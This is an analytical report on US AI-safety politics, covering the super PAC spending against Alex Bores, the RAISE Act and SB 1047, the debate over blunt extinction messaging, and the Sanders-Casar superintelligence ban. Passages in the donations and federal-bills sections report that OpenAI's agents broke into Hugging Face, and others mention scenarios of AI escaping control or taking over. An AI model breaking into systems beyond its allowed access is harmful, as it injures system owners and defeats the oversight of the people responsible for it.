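The complaint about a patchwork of state laws was substantive, and opponents had also raised it against SB 1047. But Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act weakened it by making New York's law resemble California's, and Congress had still not passed a national standard that could replace the state laws.

Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, were closer on policy than their slogans implied. Both accepted some guardrails, including protections for children online. They disagreed mainly about when federal law should override state law, and beliefs about extinction risk do not settle that question.

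### What voters saw

The group's first advertisement against Bores, released in late 2025, attacked his support for AI regulation and the RAISE Act. The second attacked his past work at Palantir, a data analysis company whose software federal immigration authorities use. This attack had no bearing on whether AI companies should report safety incidents. It was a plausible way to hurt a Democrat in a Manhattan primary, but an odd choice for a group whose donors included a Palantir co-founder.

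In Texas the group said even less about AI regulation. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), its Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for the congressional candidate Chris Gober, which called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". It praised his support for technology investment that would help "defeat China" but did not explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination.

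Polls suggest a reason for this choice. NOTUS cited a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 percent of Americans favored AI safety even if it meant slower development. Calling Bores a doomer in an advertisement would have reminded voters that he wanted to regulate AI, and most of them probably agreed with him. Investors, technology executives and federal officials already associated the word with a fringe movement, so it could do more damage among them.

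This is a reasonable inference from a small number of advertisements, but campaign habits could explain some of the same evidence. Super PACs funded by one industry often avoid mentioning it and use whatever attack works best in the district. Fairshake's 2024 advertisements did much the same with crypto. The advertisements may therefore have focused on Palantir more to sway Democratic primary voters in Manhattan than as part of any deliberate plan to keep the doomer label out of public view.

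### The race in Manhattan

Bores was running for the open seat in New York's 12th Congressional District, and he used the attack to raise money the day the group announced it. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that he had not been close to being the front-runner when the group singled him out, and that its opposition boosted his campaign.

He also had wealthy allies. Public First, a rival network founded by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, pledged $50 million to support candidates of both parties who favored AI regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money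 on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), but Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. Sacks's allies could fairly say that Anthropic and its chief executive were now spending heavily to shape regulation, just as a16z was on the other side.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge's count from federal records put the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Even by that count, more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on all primaries went to this one House primary.

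In June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member. Leading the Future had kept Bores out of Congress, but Lasher held similar views on the RAISE Act, the law that had made Bores a target. Lasher had co-sponsored the act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. He later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

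Nathan Calvin, who had lobbied for SB 1047 and was now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened. He said the backlash had brought Bores to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is a partisan in this dispute, and his explanation leaves out the $15 million that Public First spent. Bores might have risen because voters resented the attacks, because his allies advertised heavily, or for both reasons.

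Vlasto did not claim credit for the defeat when Axios asked about it. He said the group would continue to back candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". This message was milder than the one seven months earlier about handcuffing the country.

The group may also have hoped to frighten other legislators away from AI bills, which it could do without winning every race. This effect would be hard to detect because there is no record of the bills that legislators decide not to introduce. At least one legislator was clearly not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, criticized AI super PAC money during his campaign for the state Senate. He won in June and promised to continue his work on AI.

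### Donations dry up

In April 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). By July the super PAC had $31 million available (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). It reported no new donations for the third quarter. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin calculated that the network had spent only $28.4 million on races and still had more than $20 million (*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026).

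Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and an aide to Conway said Conway regretted giving anything. Hashim blamed the group for alienating Democratic donors with partisan moves and for failing to anticipate how AI incidents would affect public opinion. The second explanation fits the timing, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, at the start of the quarter without donations. But the employees' objections and the partisan moves could have reduced donations even without the break-in.

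New opponents of Leading the Future appeared as its funds stopped growing. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, had by mid-October spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Another new safety PAC, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Public First gave a further $3 million to a super PAC backing Wiener, who was running for Congress.

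Leading the Future spent $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Two years earlier, opponents of SB 1047 had used "kill switch" as a pejorative for the bill's shutdown requirement.

### The November elections

The group spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report cited by Stan. Its largest spending in a competitive race was for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan reported that two super PACs linked to the group spent $4.8 million to support her. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million in AI money across her primary runoff and the general election. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

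In North Carolina's 1st District, the group had spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her in the general election, and the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, kept the seat.

Public First had mixed results. It spent about $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, a Republican who lost. But it had spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary to support Rhett Marques, another Republican, who lost in November. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to data centers helped shape important races. Candidates supported by either network could therefore lose for reasons unrelated to AI safety laws, so the results are poor evidence of how voters judged the RAISE Act or the people behind it.

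Leading the Future's election results are also poor evidence of its influence in the races it won. White argues that industry super PACs put small sums behind near-certain winners partly to improve their win rates. The group still had just over $20 million after the election. Sherrod Brown, whose 2024 defeat had been the most persuasive example of its model's success, was returning to the Senate despite more than $64 million in crypto spending against him and for his opponent.

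## The dispute over whether talk of extinction helped the opponents

People who feared extinction from AI drew opposite lessons from the veto of SB 1047. Some concluded that the bill had asked for slightly too much. On that view, blunter advocacy would have given opponents more to attack. Others blamed the veto on the bill's caution and thought advocates had helped their opponents by holding back. They argued for maximal messaging, which means publicly stating the full fear (extinction) or the full demand (a halt or ban), regardless of what legislators are ready to accept.

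### Too controversial or too timid

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with him. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published in June 2025, Soares (2025) recalled advising the people drafting SB 1047 to say explicitly that AI threatened human extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. One of them, a friend of his, thought the veto showed that this advice was wrong. The friend believed the bill was just slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law.

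Soares thought politicians had misunderstood what the bill was for. He quoted Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, who warned against "artificial roadblocks" in the race with China, and J.D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio, who said that regulation would protect established technology companies from new competitors. Soares thought both men were reacting to regulatory capture of an ordinary young industry, which he found understandable. He asked why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose a bill about annual reports. The mismatch, he said, looks "fishy" and makes listeners suspect another motive.

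Brian Chau's response to the August amendments fits this account, since he took each concession as a sign of deceit. But people who fear the worst can honestly propose a small step, because it may be the most they can pass or may produce the evidence they need for a larger one. Some of them also think disaster is possible but unlikely. One commenter on the post, writing from the perspective of someone who puts the risk at about 25 percent, said they could not honestly call for AI development to stop, because a movement to stop it might make matters worse. The commenter compared such a movement to the Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would follow.

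Soares also made SB 1047 sound milder than it was. He described it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, omitting the outside audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

### What Cruz and Vance had heard

Vance made his remark at a Senate hearing on privacy and AI on July 11, 2024, more than two months before the veto. Tech Policy Press published the exchange in *Transcript* (Miller, 2024). Vance said he had real worries about AI, such as chatbots that help predators reach children, but feared that such worries would be used to justify premature rules. He said chief executives of large technology companies often came to Congress to describe "terrible safety dangers" and ask for regulation, and he suspected that the resulting rules would favor those companies.

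At the same hearing, Cruz said that the Biden administration and many of his colleagues were basing their proposals on "hysterical doomsday prophecies". In his prepared remarks for July 31, when the Senate Commerce Committee voted on several federal AI bills, he called existential dangers "all theoretical" and accused AI companies of exaggerating them to obtain a new bureaucracy that would protect the companies from competition. The committee published the remarks as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*.

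Cruz had therefore heard the extinction claim, which complicates Soares's reading. He rejected it and treated it as a reason to distrust the legislation, much as Andreessen had a year earlier. The most notable bill that day, according to the newsletter Transformer, would have formally established the federal AI Safety Institute and directed it to develop standards and voluntary guidelines. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft supported the bill. Cruz said that AI legislation should be "incremental and targeted", yet he used the fear of extinction against a package that included this bill.

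Both senators distrusted companies that issued warnings and stood to gain from the resulting rules. Blunter advocates might have answered part of this suspicion by calling for a ban on the most advanced systems, which would be hard to portray as a favor to the companies building them. But a stronger warning attached to an expensive license would have looked even more like the scheme Cruz described.

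Vance, by then vice president, was still warning about overregulation when he addressed an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Later that year he read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. When an interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends took this as a commitment to a suicidal race, but Soares was encouraged that Vance had taken the question seriously. Neither reading is evidence that Vance had become more willing to support a safety bill.

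### Passing a bill or changing the conversation

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected in the comments on the post. He thought a more restrictive SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass, because opponents could have attacked it more easily and fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it, since the AI companies and venture capitalists surely would not have. He also thought politicians in Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved, which would mean bold messaging had contributed little.

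Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, built around the threat of extinction, not the same bill with a few more restrictions. He then conceded much of Shlegeris's point. He recalled telling the drafters that his approach would make the bill less likely to pass but would have a better effect on public debate, though he admitted that this memory might be hindsight.

The two men therefore disagreed partly about goals. Shlegeris thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, so he saw a lower chance of passage as a serious drawback. Soares thought a bill about annual reports led legislators to believe that such reports could solve the problem, and he was willing to risk losing the vote to avoid that. Someone could accept Shlegeris's prediction about the vote and still agree with Soares.

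Soares went further and suggested that SB 1047 had done harm by turning Cruz and Vance against regulation and making Newsom and Nancy Pelosi more resistant to doing much. The evidence for this is thin. Cruz and Vance were discussing federal proposals in July 2024, and Newsom signed SB 53 three months after Soares's post.

Soares's evidence that bluntness works came mostly from private conversations and early readers of his book. He and Yudkowsky had asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares also described a dinner in late 2024 at which he urged other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest remark any of them made was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence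 (AI far more capable than people) might wipe out humanity.

These stories show that some influential people were ready to hear about extinction, and that advocates sometimes underestimated them. They don't show that a legislator would vote for a bill because of the risk of extinction. Most elected officials declined to comment on the book, including some who praised it in private.

The endorsements surprised the friend who had worked on SB 1047 because they didn't match the friend's sense of the Overton window, the range of political positions people can voice without being dismissed. But the friend still wasn't sure that the bill should have been bolder, since the blunt talk that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

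### Smaller bills and the search for goodwill

Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, offered different advice the day after the veto. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball (2024) called the bill sweeping, though its supporters often described it as light. Besides safety duties and audits, it included identity checks on data center customers, whistleblower protections and a public computing program. Only its liability rules had received much public debate. He suggested splitting the bill into smaller parts and considering audits, whistleblower protections and transparency separately.

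Ball did not fault the sponsors for their fears. He thought safety advocates were often naive about technology but credited them with seeing the future before many others, including himself. He worried that they might respond to the veto by allying with unions, campaigners against misinformation and other critics of technology in a general movement against AI.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reported that many supporters of SB 1047 had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. They said that friends of Silicon Valley had designed a light bill and the industry had fought it without restraint, so the next bill would come from people who disliked technology and would be much harsher. Alexander told Ball that the sponsors had already weakened SB 1047 considerably and that the industry had ignored the concessions. He wanted evidence that any opponents would have accepted a slightly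 weaker version.

Anthropic moved to cautious support after legislators adopted some of its amendments, which is a partial answer to Alexander. Newsom later signed SB 53, a narrower law that kept two of the three parts Ball had listed, transparency and whistleblower protection. That is a better answer to Alexander and the best support for the view of Soares's friend, although SB 53 also had the advantage of backing from the governor's own advisers.

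Alexander was right about the investors, however. Leading the Future continued to spend heavily against Alex Bores after Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act. Moderation helped persuade governors to sign bills, but it didn't satisfy a super PAC whose donors opposed state regulation in general.

### Opponents who gave their reasons

Some ordinary opponents of SB 1047 explained their views in the comments on *Sad times for AI safety*, a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had supported the bill. One reader, called Opt, asked for a causal theory of how AI would lead to catastrophe, comparable to the equations that predict the force of a nuclear explosion. Opt also objected that a jury would decide after a disaster whether the developer of an open model had tested it adequately. But Opt took biological weapons seriously and favored severe restrictions on any model that testing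 showed could help terrorists make them.

Aaronson replied that scientists in 1939 had no good estimates of an atomic bomb's power either. Anyone who considered only proven harms then would have found a few cases of radiation poisoning and dismissed controls on uranium as hysterical.

A narrow bill might have won over an opponent like Opt, who evidently found the case less convincing because of the talk of superintelligence. This counts against Soares's belief that the more palatable concerns are often no more persuasive. Other readers probably could not have been won over. Hyman Rosen, another commenter on Aaronson's post, dismissed the "quasi-SF, quasi-religious fears" of doomers and was glad that every attempt to control AI research was failing. A reader of Ball's article wrote that "Doomers are dangerous", arguing that people who think they are saving humanity will excuse exaggeration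 and even lies.

Changing the bill would not have satisfied that last reader, who distrusted the people behind it. Similarly, one of Soares's commenters suspected that users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, mainly wanted to attack effective altruism and found the implausibility of an AI apocalypse a convenient way to do it. If so, advocates would have gained little by softening their language, because their critics already knew what they believed. However, this evidence comes from a few self-selected commenters, none of whom had a vote on SB 1047.

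### Experiments on radicals and moderates

Sociologists have studied the more general question of whether radicals make moderates look reasonable by contrast or discredit everyone who shares their cause. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested both possibilities in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, using two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change.

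Participants first read about an activist group whose agenda and tactics the researchers varied separately. The climate group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one year. The tactics ranged from peaceful marches to damaging property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

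Radical tactics by one group helped the more moderate group. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderates was 73.2 when the other group had used radical tactics and 69.3 when it had not. Participants also saw the moderates as less extreme and identified with them more. A radical agenda made much less difference. It slightly increased identification with the moderates in the animal rights experiment but had no significant effect on support for them in either experiment. Both radical tactics and radical agendas reduced support for the group that adopted them.

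A call to ban superintelligence is a radical agenda, but most people who make it use ordinary tactics such as books, articles and lobbying. The findings therefore suggest that the call would neither help nor hurt moderate advocates much. Simpson and colleagues gave two reasons for caution. Their participants read about both groups in quick succession, which probably made them more likely to contrast the two. Outside the laboratory, opponents may also tie the moderates to the radicals on purpose, which could cancel the benefit or reverse it. Andreessen, Chau and Cruz did this, but the experiments did not include opponents making that link.

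Other research is less favorable to radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme tactics lowered support for the cause itself. Its definition of such tactics includes inflammatory rhetoric, which might cover Yudkowsky's passage about airstrikes but probably not a calm statement that AI could kill everyone. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two further experiments, with 485 and 455 participants.

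*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested some critics' claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, people saw five news items about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. The items about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely in any case. One experiment suggested that people came to see those harms as less serious, but the effect did not appear when the researchers repeated the test.

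This result should reassure advocates who worry that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns, but it leaves open whether such talk makes an incremental bill harder to pass. Neither Simpson and colleagues nor Hoes and Gilardi tested what happens when an opponent calls a bill's sponsors doomers. Both also studied members of the public, whereas one governor decided the fate of SB 1047. In a more direct experiment, all participants would see the same bill, some would be told that its sponsors fear extinction, and others would also see an opponent's attack. Ideally, the participants would include legislators or their staff.

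### A ban beside milder bills

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that reflected the maximal messaging. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

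*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence broadly. It included any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition drew an objection unrelated to doomers, which Reason made in the title of *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

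The ban gave opponents of milder federal bills a chance to present it as the real goal of everyone who wanted regulation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, did not do so in its response that day, *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban a profound mistake and said that many of the most dire risks remained speculative and that China would not stop. But he also wanted safety research and testing to continue and asked Congress to strengthen them. He did not mention the milder bills, although his alternative to a ban was closer to them than to Andreessen's position in 2023. This was only one press release, and lobbyists may have argued differently in private.

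Those bills already had supporters and opponents before Sanders and Casar acted. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. The draft would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By mid-June, industry, civil society and labor groups had opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

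Some of that opposition came from safety advocates. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told ArcaMax that he liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but opposed it because it would override state laws.

In late July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. OpenAI had just admitted that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, and Senator Mark Warner had introduced a bill on testing models before release, as Tech Policy Press (2026) reported. All of this happened more than a month before the ban, so the ban could not have caused it.

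By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They were stricter than the June draft but much milder than a ban, as one would expect if Sanders and Casar had made room for moderates to ask for more. But the Hugging Face break-in and the Democratic victory in November could have had the same effect. Casar had meanwhile narrowed his immediate aim. In November, according to Reason, he named a ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.
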